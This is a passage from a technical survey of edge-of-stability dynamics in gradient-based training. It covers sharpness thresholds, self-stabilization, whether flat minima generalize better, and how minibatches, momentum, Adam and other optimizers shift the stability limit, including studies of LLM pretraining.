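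With products, this is no longer true. Let sᵢ be the slope of the loss with respect to the i-th coefficient. One step changes uᵢ by −ηsᵢvᵢ and vᵢ by −ηsᵢuᵢ, which gives

new (uᵢ² − vᵢ²) = (1 − η²sᵢ²)(uᵢ² − vᵢ²)

The same kind of shrinkage occurred on the toy loss, where it moved the weights between minima that all compute the same function. Here, the shrinkage differs between inputs, which changes the final coefficients.

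Gradient flow that starts from small weights approximately minimizes the sum of the coefficients' absolute values, so it favors solutions that use few inputs. Even and colleagues proved that if gradient descent fits the data, it ends close to where gradient flow would have ended from a smaller starting point, whose size depends on the accumulated shrinkage. The more shrinkage an input's weights have accumulated, the more heavily its coefficient is penalized.

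In full-batch training, large steps make it harder for gradient descent to find the few relevant inputs, even though they shrink its effective starting point. The slopes sᵢ are largest for the relevant inputs, so large steps penalize the coefficients that should be large. In minibatch training with one example at a time, the shrinkage is spread more evenly and large steps help. Even and colleagues confirmed this with 20 examples and 30 inputs, three of which were relevant. As the step size increased, the test error rose for full-batch gradient descent and fell for the minibatch version.

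The effect becomes much stronger near the largest step size at which training converges. The sparse solution is then too sharp to be stable, so the relevant coefficients oscillate and drift toward zero until the sharpness is just below 2/η. In this model, the step size clearly selects a different function, but a worse one.

### Threshold neurons

*Learning threshold neurons via the "edge of stability"* (Ahn, Bubeck and colleagues, 2022) describes a case in which crossing the threshold makes a network learn something useful. Each example has d = 200 inputs containing random noise, and one input also carries a signal of +3 or −3. The task is to identify the sign of the signal. The network has only three trainable numbers: a bias b shared by all its ReLU units, and output weights a⁺ for the units that respond to positive inputs and a⁻ for those that respond to negative ones. If b is negative,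 a unit outputs zero for inputs below a certain size, which filters out much of the noise. Ahn and colleagues call such a unit a threshold neuron.

The bias b started at 0 and hardly moved at step sizes of 0.000025 and 0.00025. At 0.0025 it fell noticeably, while the loss rose and fell and the sum a⁺ + a⁻ oscillated. All three runs covered the same amount of gradient-flow time, so the largest step size did not simply get further along the same path.

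The switch happens near η = 8π/d², or about 0.00063. In their simplified model of early training, this is the stability threshold: at b = 0, the effective curvature for the oscillating sum is d²/4π, and the threshold is two divided by that curvature. Above that step size, the oscillation grows until b becomes more negative, which lowers the curvature. Self-stabilization therefore has to change the function, because the simplified model has no weights that compute the same function with lower sharpness.

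For the simplified model, Ahn and colleagues proved that the final bias stays within order 1/d² of zero if η is below the switch and becomes substantially negative if η is above it. They also saw biases fall steadily while the loss changed unevenly in a ResNet trained on two classes of CIFAR-10. This suggests something similar happens in larger networks, but the proof doesn't cover them.

### Which training examples benefit

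Kwag, Ganesh and colleagues (2026), in *Edge of Stability Selectively Shapes Learning Across the Data Distribution*, looked for effects on the function in a more realistic network. It has two hidden layers of 512 ReLU units and learns to distinguish automobiles from trucks in 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, using full-batch gradient descent and squared error. They tracked four groups of 50 training examples:

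- *inliers*, which are close to the average image of their class
- *boundary points*, whose nearest neighbors are a mixture of both classes
- *input-outliers*, which are images shifted far away from the other class, with correct labels
- *output-outliers*, which are typical images with the wrong label.

When the sharpness first reached the threshold of 200, they split the run in two. One branch continued at η = 0.01 and stayed at the edge of stability. In the other, they halved the step size, which raised the threshold to 400 and let the sharpness climb again. They compared the branches at equal gradient-flow time and repeated the experiment with five random seeds.

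The loss on both kinds of outliers fell faster in the branch that stayed at the edge, while the loss on inliers and boundary points fell faster in the other branch. Rescaling can't explain this, because two weight settings that compute the same function have the same loss on every example. The branches must have been computing different functions.

The central flow suggests why some groups gain. At the edge of stability, training follows −∇L − (α/β)∇S, where α is the rate of progressive sharpening and β is the squared length of ∇S. The second term changes the loss of group k, ℓₖ, at the rate

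−(α/β) ∇ℓₖ·∇S

Although the constraint slows the overall fall in loss, a group benefits if moving toward lower sharpness also lowers its own loss.

In their main experiments, Kwag and colleagues measured how closely each group's gradient lined up with the sharpest direction and how large the gradient remained, rather than tracking this product directly. These measurements are an imperfect substitute because the lasting push is along −∇S, not the sharpest direction. Still, two controlled changes support their account. When they shifted the input-outliers by the same distance but each in a different random direction, the group's gradient no longer lined up with the sharpest direction, and the group's advantage largely disappeared. When they switched to cross-entropy, the input-outliers' gradients lined up but soon became tiny because the network had learned those examples. The advantage then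 went to the mislabeled images, whose gradients stayed large.

Some of the artificial outliers' pixel values fall outside the normal range, so Kwag and colleagues also examined the ordinary training images. Before training reached the edge of stability, an image's distance from its class average had almost no relation to how well its gradient lined up with the sharpest direction (a rank correlation of −0.11). At the edge, the correlation was 0.39. With cats and dogs instead of vehicles, the boundary points were the farthest from their class averages, and they benefited most. The pattern of which points benefited and which were harmed also appeared in convolutional networks and with other optimizers, but it weakened as the number of classes grew.

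The comparison covers the period when one branch is at its threshold and the other is not. It shows that the step size changes the function during training, but it doesn't show that the difference lasts. When Kwag and colleagues split the run well after the sharpness had leveled off, the two branches ended up with similar results. They did find differences on new data, including in resistance to deliberately altered images near the class boundary. But those tests used a single random seed, and which branch did better depended on how far they had shifted the outliers.

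## Do solutions found with larger step sizes generalize better?

Changing the step size can change the function a network learns, but the new function doesn't necessarily generalize better. The usual argument for larger steps makes three claims: they lower sharpness, they improve results on new data, and the lower sharpness causes the improvement. The effect on sharpness is well established, at least for full-batch training in which sharpness would otherwise rise past 2/η. Many experiments, though not all, show the improvement on new data. The causal claim has the weakest support.

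### Test results at different step sizes

Damian and colleagues trained a ResNet on all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, using full-batch gradient descent with several fixed step sizes. The larger step sizes gave better results on test images. Minibatch noise can't explain the gain, because full-batch training has none. They attribute the gain to lower sharpness, but they changed only the step size, so the experiment can't separate the effect of sharpness from that of anything else that changes with step size.

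*Conflicting Biases at the Edge of Stability* (2025) covers more settings, also with full-batch gradient descent. The basic setup trains a network with three layers of ReLU units on 5,000 images from either CIFAR-10 or MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. Every run in a comparison starts from the same weights and stops at the same training loss. The results change at a critical step size, two divided by the highest sharpness that gradient flow reaches before that loss. Runs with step sizes below this value all ended with about the same sharpness as gradient flow, and none gave the best test results.

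Going above the critical step size reduced the test error, but sometimes only up to a point. On MNIST with squared error, the test error was clearly U-shaped and was lowest at an intermediate step size. The U-shape was weaker on CIFAR-10 with cross-entropy and did not appear there with squared error.

Minibatch training can show the same reversal. In *Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD toward Flat Minima* (2026), test accuracy on CIFAR-10 peaked at 80.7% with η = 0.01 and dropped to 60.9% with η = 0.1, even though the paper's measure of sharpness kept falling. Each setting had only one run, but a drop of 20 points is unlikely to be chance. A step size can be too large for training to reach a good solution.

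Ghosh, Cong and colleagues (2025), in *Variational Learning Finds Flatter Solutions at the Edge of Stability*, lowered the sharpness in a different way. Their method adds random noise to copies of the weights, computes the full-batch gradient at each copy and takes a step using the average gradient. The noise lowers the stability threshold below 2/η. On CIFAR-10, the method ended with lower sharpness and higher test accuracy than ordinary gradient descent for a Vision Transformer, a fully connected network and a ResNet. Drawing the noise from a distribution with more extreme values lowered the sharpness and raised the accuracy further.

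This is good evidence that lower sharpness and better test results can occur together. It is weaker evidence about step size, because the two methods also differ in their noise. Training with noisy weights favors solutions that still work when the weights change slightly, which might improve test results regardless of how the largest eigenvalue changes.

### Lowering the sharpness in other ways

If large steps help because they lower sharpness, other ways of lowering it should help too. Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2022), in *On the Maximum Hessian Eigenvalue and Generalization*, tested this by changing training in several ways. Most of their experiments used a VGG network on CIFAR-10, and they stopped each run at 99% training accuracy so that poor fits to the training data would not distort the comparison.

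| Change to training | Largest eigenvalue | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Larger steps, batches of 100 images | Fell | Rose |
| Larger steps, batches of 5,000 images | Fell | Leveled off |
| Larger steps and batches, in the same proportion | Fell | Stayed about the same |
| Stronger sharpness penalty, small batches | Fell | Rose |
| Stronger sharpness penalty, large batches | Fell | Did not improve, and sometimes fell |
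| Very high dropout | Fell | Fell |
| Batch normalization, with large steps | Changed little | Rose |

The sharpness penalty comes from *sharpness-aware minimization* (SAM), a training method that searches for weights whose neighbors also have low loss. Kaur and colleagues tested *dropout*, which switches off random units during training, on a smaller network that classifies pictures of clothing. Switching off up to 20% of the units improved accuracy slightly. Higher rates lowered the sharpness further but eventually reduced accuracy.

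With batches of 5,000, the final sharpness was close to 2/η, as in full-batch training, so increasing the step size did lower it. But beyond some point, accuracy stopped improving. When Kaur and colleagues replaced the ReLU units with a smoother activation function, accuracy eventually got worse as the step size increased. They also found small-batch and large-batch runs with similar sharpness but very different accuracy, so a threshold below which low sharpness starts to help isn't enough to explain the results.

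These results seem to conflict with the gains that Damian and colleagues found without minibatches. The architecture may explain the difference. Kaur and colleagues' VGG had no batch normalization in the runs where accuracy leveled off. When they added it, larger steps improved accuracy with large batches, while the sharpness at each step size stayed about the same. ResNets usually include batch normalization. So large steps can help without minibatch noise, but whether they do depends on something other than the final sharpness.

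Sharper solutions can also generalize better than flatter ones. *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* (2025) compares 240 VGG networks trained on CIFAR-10. The larger of two step sizes typically gave flatter solutions. But networks trained with regularization methods tended to be sharper than those trained without them, and the sharper solutions often generalized better. The paper's explanation is that these networks learn tighter boundaries between classes.

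### Does a better measure of sharpness help?

The largest eigenvalue may be the wrong measure, since rescaling the weights can change it without changing the function. *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (Andriushchenko, Croce et al., 2023) therefore used *adaptive sharpness*. In the main version, each weight may change by at most a small fraction of its own size, such as 0.2%, and the sharpness is the largest increase in training loss that these changes can cause. If rescaling makes a weight ten times larger, the allowed change also grows tenfold, so the measure stays the same.

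They tested two hypotheses. The strong one is that sharpness and test error are highly correlated. The weak one is only that the flattest models generalize well, which would allow some sharp models to do well too. Neither held up in any of their main settings:

- They compared 56 Vision Transformers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs. The test errors ranged from 21.8% to 37.2%, but their correlation with sharpness was close to zero or negative.
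- CLIP is a model pretrained on images and captions. Among 72 versions of it, nearly all fine-tuned on ImageNet, sharpness did not predict which did best on ordinary test photographs. On sketches and other unusual images, the flatter models did worse.
- They also compared 50 copies of the language model BERT, fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another. On one set of unusual sentences, the errors ranged from 45% to 95%, but the rank correlation with sharpness was at most 0.04.

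CLIP models fine-tuned with larger steps reached flatter solutions but made more errors on the unusual images. Andriushchenko and colleagues' explanation is that small steps preserve more of what the model learned in pretraining, which covered a much wider range of images.

They then trained 200 ResNets and 200 Vision Transformers on CIFAR-10 and kept only the models with at most 1% training error. Among ResNets trained with the same data augmentation (random changes to the training images), flatter models generalized better. But across all the ResNets, the correlation between sharpness and test error was 0.30 or −0.36, depending on whether they normalized the outputs before measuring sharpness. For Vision Transformers it was as low as −0.68. Sharpness correlated more consistently with step size than with test error, and larger steps gave flatter models in both architectures.

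This suggests how a misleading correlation can arise. If a set of models differs mainly in step size, and large steps help on that task, flatness will correlate with good results even if it contributes nothing to them. Andriushchenko and colleagues add that when large steps help, the benefit is closely tied to minibatch noise. That fits Kaur and colleagues' VGG results, where the benefit faded with larger batches, but it doesn't fit Damian and colleagues' full-batch results very well.

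They also give a reason to doubt that any measure of sharpness works for every task. In the model where each coefficient is a product of two weights, one way of adjusting for scale makes average-case sharpness equal to the sum of the coefficients' absolute values and worst-case sharpness equal to the largest of them. The coefficients (2, 0, 0, 0) have a sum of 2 and a maximum of 2, while (1, 1, 1, 1) have a sum of 4 and a maximum of 1, so the first set is flatter by the average-case measure and the second is flatter by the worst-case measure. The average-case measure is a good guide if only a few inputs matter, and the worst-case measure is better if many do.

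### Flat solutions that memorize and sharp ones that generalize

Dinh and colleagues had already shown that sharp solutions can generalize well. In *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization*, Wen, Li and Ma (2023) asked whether the flattest solutions always do. They measured flatness by the sum of the Hessian's eigenvalues instead of the largest one. In their setup, each example has d inputs, all +1 or −1, and the right answer is the product of the first two.

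In a two-layer ReLU network without biases in the first layer, all of the flattest solutions provably generalize, given somewhat more than d training examples, where d is the input dimension. This is no longer true with biases, because a hidden unit can then be on for one training example and off for every other possible input. A network with one such unit per training example fits the data perfectly, outputs zero for everything else, and is as flat as a solution can be. If inputs have 30 binary coordinates and there are 100 training examples, this network is right on only 100 of about a billion possible inputs. Without a bias, a unit is on for at least a quarter of all possible inputs, so it can't single out one example.

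Another solution is equally flat and gets every input right, so flatness alone can't decide between the two. Wen and colleagues trained several architectures with SAM to see which kind of solution it would find:

| Two-layer network | Do all the flattest solutions generalize? | Did SAM find one that generalizes? |
|---|---|---|
| No biases | Yes | Yes |
| With biases | No | No |
| Simplified batch normalization | Yes, for suitable training sets | Yes |
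| Simplified layer normalization | No | Yes |

The last row is the strangest, because some of the flattest solutions generalize poorly, yet SAM found one that generalizes well. Something besides flatness must have guided it, but Wen and colleagues did not identify what. Their results are about SAM and the sum of the eigenvalues, so they aren't a direct test of large steps, but they do rule out the general argument that a flat solution must generalize well.

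Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, give a less artificial counterexample using real images. They trained networks on different fractions of MNIST and CIFAR-10, then compared them using only the loss on a small training set. A network trained on all 60,000 MNIST images also fits any 600 of them, so it is one of the possible solutions when training on just those 600. To measure how flat each solution was, they moved the weights in 500 random directions until the loss on the small set exceeded a limit, and used the distances to estimate the size of the low-loss region.

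The networks trained on more data had much smaller low-loss regions, yet they generalized far better. So the best available solutions on the small set's loss landscape were sharp, and training on the small set never found them. When Fan and colleagues varied the batch size instead of the amount of data, larger regions did go with better test accuracy. The relationship between flatness and generalization therefore depends on how the solutions are obtained. These comparisons use the size of a low-loss region rather than the largest eigenvalue, so they don't prove that a large step size would exclude the better networks, but they do undermine the assumption that flatter is better.

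### Beyond one eigenvalue

All of these measures apply to a single setting of the weights, but at the edge of stability, training with a fixed step size may never settle at one. *Generalization at the Edge of Stability* (Tuci, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) proposes studying the attractor, the full set of weight settings that training keeps moving through in the long run.

The *sharpness dimension* measures the complexity of this set by how one training step changes the distance between two nearby weight settings. Along an eigenvector with eigenvalue a, the step multiplies the distance by |1 − ηa|. The logarithm of this factor is positive if the distance grows and negative if it shrinks. The calculation adds these logarithms from largest to smallest, stopping before the total would become negative. The dimension is the number of terms added, plus the total divided by the absolute value of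 the next term.

For example, take η = 0.01, so the threshold is 200, and suppose a model has three weights:

| Eigenvalues | Factors | Logarithms | Sharpness dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250, 10, 50 | 1.5, 0.9, 0.5 | 0.41, −0.11, −0.69 | 2 + 0.30/0.69 = 2.43 |
| 250, 10, 90 | 1.5, 0.9, 0.1 | 0.41, −0.11, −2.30 | 2 + 0.30/2.30 = 2.13 |

The largest eigenvalue is the same in both cases, but the dimension is lower in the second because one direction shrinks faster. The full definition averages over the random minibatches and takes the worst case over the attractor. In a real network, most eigenvalues are close to zero, so their factors are close to 1 and each adds almost a full dimension. The dimension depends on how many of these near-zero eigenvalues there are and how strongly the other directions shrink.

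Tuci and colleagues bound the gap between the loss on new data and the training loss. With high probability, the bound holds everywhere on the attractor. The main term grows with the square root of the sharpness dimension divided by the number of training examples. Another term grows with how much the attractor depends on the particular training set, a quantity that is hard to measure.

The theorem requires a bounded loss, smooth updates and similar rates of stretching across the attractor. It also requires the running total of the logarithms to start at zero or above, so it doesn't cover training in which every direction shrinks. It therefore can't show that training at the edge of stability generalizes better than stable training. Even a dimension below the number of weights may still be too large to give a useful bound, since a network can have millions of weights.

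The experiments test an easier claim, that a higher dimension goes with a larger gap. Tuci and colleagues first trained a network of 12,960 weights, small enough for them to compute every eigenvalue, on MNIST with 25 combinations of step size and batch size. Of all the measures they compared, the sharpness dimension correlated most strongly with the gap, while the top logarithm alone had a weak negative correlation. On a network of 278,800 weights, where they had to estimate the eigenvalues, the dimension again did best across the whole grid, but a measure based on the training path did slightly better when they varied only the step size or only the batch size.

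They also studied *grokking*, in which a network fits its training data early but starts to do well on new data only much later. In small networks learning to add numbers modulo 97, the dimension followed the gap about as well as the other measures or better. They also trained GPT-2, a language model with 124 million weights, on Wikipedia text. With AdamW, a popular variant of Adam, ordinary sharpness had a strong *negative* correlation with the gap. Estimates of the dimension had the most consistent positive correlations with the gap across three optimizers.

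This supports using the whole spectrum instead of one eigenvalue. But a network that has learned little can have a small gap and a high test error. The results are also correlations across runs, so they don't show whether lowering the dimension would reduce either one.

### What large steps give up

Large steps can also make a solution worse in some respects. In the experiments in *Conflicting Biases at the Edge of Stability*, the final sharpness fell roughly as 2/η above the critical step size, but the sum of the weights' absolute values rose roughly in proportion to η. Other measures of the weights' overall size also rose. The same trade-off appeared in convolutional networks, ResNets and Vision Transformers. Small weights often go with simple functions, and gradient flow favors small weights in some models. A larger step size therefore weakens a potentially useful bias toward small weights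 while strengthening another potentially useful bias, toward low sharpness.

The paper analyzes a small model in which the two biases lead to different functions. The coefficient of each input is the square of a weight, and there is a single training example. Suppose its inputs are 1 and 2 and its target is 2. These functions of the inputs z₁ and z₂ all fit it:

| Function | Sum of coefficients | Sharpness | Unstable for η above |
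|---|---|---|---|
| z₂ | 1 | 16 | 0.125 |
| z₁ + ½z₂ | 1.5 | 12 | 0.167 |
| 2z₁ | 2 | 8 | 0.25 |

From small, equal starting weights, gradient flow ends close to z₂, which has the smallest coefficients. With η = 0.2, gradient descent can't settle there, and any solution it settles on must have a coefficient of at least 1.5 for z₁.

The paper proves that, on average over the random training example, neither the solution with the smallest coefficients nor the flattest one has the lowest error on new data. The solution with the smallest coefficients does better than the flattest one in this regression model, but worse in a similarly simple classification model.

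The training example alone doesn't determine which function is right. The larger step size rules out z₂ either way, which helps if the true function is 2z₁ but excludes the correct answer if it is z₂.

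## Does the threshold still govern training with minibatches and other optimizers?

With minibatches, or with an optimizer such as AdamW, the usual choice for language models, training still tends to reach a stability limit that depends on the step size. But the limit usually applies to a quantity other than the sharpness of the full training loss. In 2021, Cohen and colleagues observed that when training with minibatches, the sharpness was clearly affected by the step size and batch size but didn't settle at 2/η.

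### Each minibatch has its own curvature

The loss on each minibatch has its own Hessian. Suppose a model has two weights, x and y, and two training examples, whose losses are 10x² and 10y². The full loss is their average, 5x² + 5y², which has a sharpness of 10. With η = 0.15, the threshold 2/η is 13.3, so full-batch gradient descent converges, multiplying both weights by −0.5 at every step. SGD with one example per batch picks x or y at random and multiplies it by 1 − 0.15 × 20 = −2, leaving the other weight unchanged, so both weights grow without limit. SGD converges here only if η is below 2/20 = 0.1, where 20 is the curvature of each minibatch loss along its own gradient.

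Andreyev and Beneventano (2024), in *Edge of Stochastic Stability*, call the average of this curvature batch sharpness:

batch sharpness = E[g_Bᵀ H_B g_B] / E[‖g_B‖²]

Here g_B and H_B are the gradient and Hessian of the loss on minibatch B, and E is the average over random minibatches. In the example, batch sharpness is 20 for batches of one and 10 for the full batch.

The experiments used fully connected networks, convolutional networks and a ResNet, trained on 8,000 CIFAR-10 images with squared error and no momentum. Batch sharpness rose to 2/η and stayed near it, whatever the batch size. The full-loss sharpness leveled off below 2/η, at lower values for smaller batches. With large enough batches, it approached the value it reaches in full-batch training. Occasionally, a run of unusually sharp minibatches set off a catapult, after which batch sharpness fell and then climbed back to 2/η.

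A value of 2/η isn't proof of instability, though. SGD never stands still, because the gradient differs from batch to batch, and it wobbles around the minimum even in a gentle quadratic valley. One step changes the full loss by about

−η‖∇L‖² + ½η² E[g_Bᵀ H g_B]

on average, where H is the full-loss Hessian. Once the loss has stopped falling on average, this is zero, so the ratio E[g_Bᵀ H g_B]/‖∇L‖² must equal 2/η however flat the landscape is. Andreyev and Beneventano found this ratio near 2/η for most of training, including the period when batch sharpness was still rising.

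The experiments distinguished harmless oscillation from real instability by changing the settings mid-run. Raising the step size or shrinking the batches after batch sharpness had reached 2/η made the loss spike, and batch sharpness then resettled at the threshold. The change in batch size is the more informative test because it leaves 2/η unchanged. Full-loss sharpness was already below that value, so a limit on it would not have predicted a spike.

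Lowering the step size let both kinds of sharpness rise again. But the full-loss sharpness ended up lower than in runs that used the smaller step size from the start, so it depends on the run's history as well as its final settings.

### How far below 2/η does the sharpness settle?

Liao, Kolomvaki and Kyrillidis (2026), in *SGD at the Edge of Stability*, derive the gap between 2/η and the full-loss sharpness from self-stabilization. They start from Damian and colleagues' two update rules, in which x is the displacement along the sharpest direction and y is the sharpness minus 2/η. Minibatches add a random term to the first rule:

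new x = −(1 + ηy)x − ηζ

Here ζ is the error of the minibatch gradient along the sharpest direction. Its average is zero; call its variance v. The second rule is unchanged on average, so sharpness holds steady only if the average of x² is 2α/β, as in full-batch training. (As before, α is the rate of progressive sharpening and β is the squared length of ∇S.) But the noise now adds η²v to the average of x² at every step. To keep x² at the same size, the valley has to damp the oscillation slightly:

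(1 + ηy)² · 2α/β + η²v = 2α/β

For small y, the solution is y = −ηβv/(4α). Liao and colleagues call the size of this shift the stochastic sharpness gap. With the numbers from the earlier example (η = 0.01, α = 100 and β = 2,000,000), a noise variance of 0.2 gives a gap of about 10, so the sharpness settles near 190 instead of 200.

Halving the batch size doubles v, so the formula predicts that the gap is inversely proportional to the batch size. It also predicts a larger gap when progressive sharpening is weak, because a narrow oscillation is then enough to hold the sharpness steady, and the noise can cause most of that oscillation.

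Liao and colleagues tested the first prediction on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images with η = 0.01. A tanh network settled at a sharpness of 207.8 with the full batch, 207.4 with batches of 1,000 and 190.8 with batches of 50. In a convolutional network, batches of 50 lowered the sharpness much more, from 202 to 131. In the tanh network, the gap shrank as the batch size to the power −1.27, while the theory predicts −1. The scaling agrees decently with the theory, but the absolute size of the gap is harder to check because it is sensitive to how one measures α.

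Andreyev and Beneventano had looked for a power law of this kind and found none. The conflict may come partly from different definitions of the gap. They measured it from 2/η, while Liao and colleagues measured it from the sharpness of the full-batch run. In the tanh network with batches of 1,000, the sharpness is above 200, so the gap from 2/η would be negative.

A deeper disagreement is about why sharpness settles below 2/η in SGD. When Andreyev and Beneventano added random noise to full-batch gradients, matching for each weight the variance that minibatches of 16 would produce, the sharpness did not settle below 2/η. It did so only when they created the noise by randomly reweighting the training examples, which changes the Hessian as well as the gradient. The two-weight example shows that SGD can be unstable without gradient noise. At x = y = 0, every example has a zero gradient, yet SGD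 with η = 0.15 is unstable there.

Liao and colleagues' derivation includes noise in the gradient but not in the Hessian, so it is probably incomplete for small batches, as are theories that treat minibatch noise only as a kind of temperature.

### Momentum and adaptive step sizes

With *momentum*, each step continues part of the previous one. In Polyak's version,

new x = x + μ(x − previous x) − η × slope

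where μ is often 0.9. (Most papers write β for μ.) To find the threshold in a valley with curvature a, consider the borderline case in which the weight jumps forever between 1 and −1. If it is now at 1, then −1 = 1 + 2μ − ηa, so the threshold for a is (2 + 2μ)/η.

Nesterov's version first moves the weight to where momentum alone would take it, here 1 + 2μ, and computes the slope there. The borderline case is then −1 = (1 − ηa)(1 + 2μ), so the threshold is (2 + 2μ)/(η(1 + 2μ)). Cohen and colleagues found in 2021 that sharpness in full-batch training with momentum rises to these thresholds, just as it rises to 2/η without momentum.

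| Method, with μ = 0.9 | Threshold | Value at η = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| No momentum | 2/η | 200 |
| Polyak momentum | 3.8/η | 380 |
| Nesterov momentum | 1.36/η | 136 |
| Adam | 38/η, for the preconditioned sharpness | 3,800 |

The table understates the effect of Polyak momentum. On a steady slope, momentum increases the effective step size to η/(1 − μ), ten times the plain step size. Reducing η tenfold to keep the same speed makes the threshold 19 times as high as without momentum. Adam's version of momentum has this reduction built in, so its threshold is 38/η instead of 3.8/η. For optimizers in general, Lee and Lee treat the update rule as a filter on the sequence of gradients and use that filter to calculate how far the threshold shifts.

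Adam also divides each weight's step by a number that grows with the size of that weight's recent gradients, so in effect each weight has its own step size. If P is the diagonal matrix of these divisors, stability depends on the preconditioned Hessian, P^(−1/2) H P^(−1/2), whose largest eigenvalue is the preconditioned sharpness. In a valley with curvatures 20 and 1, for example, divisors of 4 and 1 give preconditioned curvatures of 5 and 1, so the preconditioned sharpness is 5.

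*A Rod Flow Model for Adam at the Edge of Stability* (2026) points out that under Adam, the ordinary sharpness can keep rising while the preconditioned sharpness stays near its threshold. A fixed step size therefore doesn't put a fixed limit on Adam's ordinary sharpness.

Weight decay hardly changes the threshold. Kalra, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues (2026) show in *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics* that weight decay lowers the threshold from 2/η to 2/η minus the decay strength. With η = 0.001 and a typical decay strength of 0.1, the threshold falls from 2,000 to 1,999.9.

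### Other ways to measure a step

Gradient descent measures the length of a step by a sum of squares, and Adam uses a weighted sum of squares. *Non-Euclidean Gradient Descent Operates at the Edge of Stability* (Islamov, Crawshaw and colleagues, 2026) extends the analysis to any norm, meaning any consistent measure of length. In one example, the length of a step is the largest change in any single weight. Steepest descent under this norm moves every weight by the same amount, up or down depending on the sign of its slope.

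The *generalized sharpness* is the largest value of dᵀHd over all steps d of length 1 in the chosen norm. With the largest-change norm, it is 21 in the valley with curvatures 20 and 1, because both weights can change by 1 at once. Under this norm, it is never lower than the ordinary sharpness.

In full-batch training of several small networks, including a Transformer, the generalized sharpness rose to 2/η and hovered at or slightly above that value. With the largest-change norm on the full CIFAR-10 dataset, the ordinary sharpness stayed well below 2/η. The exact generalized sharpness is impractical to compute for this norm, so Islamov and colleagues estimated it by repeated searches, which can miss the maximum.

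The effect of crossing this threshold is less clear. Zaika and Shumaylov (2026), in *Non-Euclidean Gradient Descent Has Many Edges of Stability*, studied this on quadratics. For norms that come from an inner product, such as those behind gradient descent and preconditioned gradient descent, almost every starting point diverges once the generalized sharpness exceeds 2/η. For any other smooth norm of the kind they consider, some quadratic has a whole range of starting points that still converge above the threshold. In one example with two weights, the first starting directions become unstable at η = 4/3 and others only at η = 2. Between these values, about a third of the directions they plotted still led to convergence. They also construct examples with any number of separate thresholds.

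Muon is a newer optimizer that treats the weights of each layer as a matrix. In *Muon Operates Beyond the Edge of Stability*, Čović, Lipshitz and colleagues (2026) found that on CIFAR-10 it stayed stable above the threshold that applies to Adam-like methods. They leave its exact limit open. One possible reason for the result is that Muon's steps correspond to a norm that doesn't come from an inner product, so there is little reason to expect an Adam-type threshold to fit.

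Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) has a limit that changes during training. Instead of using the gradient at the current weights, it uses the gradient at a point a distance ρ uphill. Long and Bartlett reported in 2024 that SAM also operates at an edge of stability, as Islamov and colleagues note. On a quadratic, requiring the weight to jump from x to −x gives the condition

S(1 + ρS/‖∇L‖) = 2/η

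With η = 0.01, ρ = 0.1 and a gradient of length 1, the limit on S is 40, a fifth of the value for gradient descent. The limit falls as the gradient shrinks.

### Do language models reach the threshold?

Measuring the sharpness of a large model takes a lot of computation, so until recently most evidence came from small networks. Kalra and colleagues use a measure called critical sharpness, which usually takes only five or six evaluations of the loss. It is 2 divided by the smallest step size at which a step in the current update direction would raise the loss.

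They first trained GPT-style models on web text with AdamW at three peak step sizes and also measured the preconditioned sharpness. The preconditioned sharpness fell during warmup, stayed at the Adam threshold while the step size was constant, and rose again when the step size decayed.

Across publicly released checkpoints of OLMo-2, a model with 7 billion weights, critical sharpness dropped early and then rose through the rest of pretraining on 4 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) and a further stage on 50 billion. This shows progressive sharpening in a model of practical size, but not that the model reached its threshold. The step size was shrinking for most of that time, so the threshold was rising too.

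The broadest test is in *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?* by Cai, Huang and colleagues (2026), who examined over 3,000 checkpoints from more than 100 AdamW runs, with models of 43 million to 787 million weights. At each checkpoint, they replaced the minibatch losses with their quadratic approximations and continued training on these with a range of step sizes. They counted a checkpoint as being at the edge of stability if the smallest step size that made the weights diverge was within 10% of the one the run was using.

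The Hessian also has negative eigenvalues, for directions in which the loss curves downward. On a quadratic approximation, the weights diverge along these directions at any step size, which complicates the test. The negative curvature was usually less than a tenth as strong as the largest positive curvature, and Cai and colleagues canceled it with a penalty term beforehand.

They found many checkpoints at the edge in all four model sizes, but there were exceptions:

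- After a large cut in the step size, training left the edge and did not return during the rest of the run. After smaller cuts, it sometimes did.
- When the peak step size was far too large, training went well beyond the edge. At a peak of 0.04, the quadratic approximation became unstable at only about a tenth of the step size in use. Such runs ended with a higher loss.
- With small enough batches, the edge disappeared. After the early phase of training, none of the step sizes they tried made the quadratic approximation blow up.

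The last exception seems to conflict with Andreyev and Beneventano's finding that batch sharpness reaches 2/η at every batch size. But Cai and colleagues halved the step size when they quartered the batch size, so their comparison doesn't show how much of the effect comes from the batch size itself. The two studies also used different optimizers, data and tests for instability.

Evidence from larger models suggests that crossing the limit can make training diverge. Ramasinghe, Thalaiyasingam and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Curvature*, trained Transformers with 640 million, 1 billion and 3 billion weights at a deliberately high peak step size of 0.008. The smallest, with 8 layers, trained smoothly. In the other two, with 16 and 32 layers, the preconditioned sharpness spiked during warmup and training diverged, so self-stabilization evidently didn't prevent this. When Ramasinghe and colleagues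 kept half the layers of the 1-billion-weight model inactive until warmup ended, it trained without diverging. However, they plot the curvature on a normalized scale, so their results don't show how close the smooth run came to 38/η.

### What carries over from full-batch training

Most of these methods still have a stability limit set by their hyperparameters, and training often reaches it. The limit is no longer simply 2/η on the full-loss sharpness, because batch size, momentum and the optimizer all change either its value or the kind of curvature it applies to.

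The earlier bounds on how much a shallow network can bend require only that the sharpness be at most 2/η. Minibatch SGD usually keeps sharpness well below that limit, so the bounds should still hold for it, and small batches may tighten them. With Polyak momentum at μ = 0.9, the same reasoning allows sharpness up to 3.8/η, so the bounds are looser. With Adam, the step size alone gives no such bound, because the limit on ordinary sharpness also depends on the divisors in P, which change throughout training.

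## What do arguments from volume in parameter space claim, and how have they fared?

According to the volume account of why neural networks generalize, weights that compute simple, well-generalizing functions fill far more of weight space than weights that merely memorize the training data. Almost any method that fits the data would then be likely to find a good solution, and the choice of step size, batch size and optimizer would have only a minor effect on generalization.

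### Two kinds of volume

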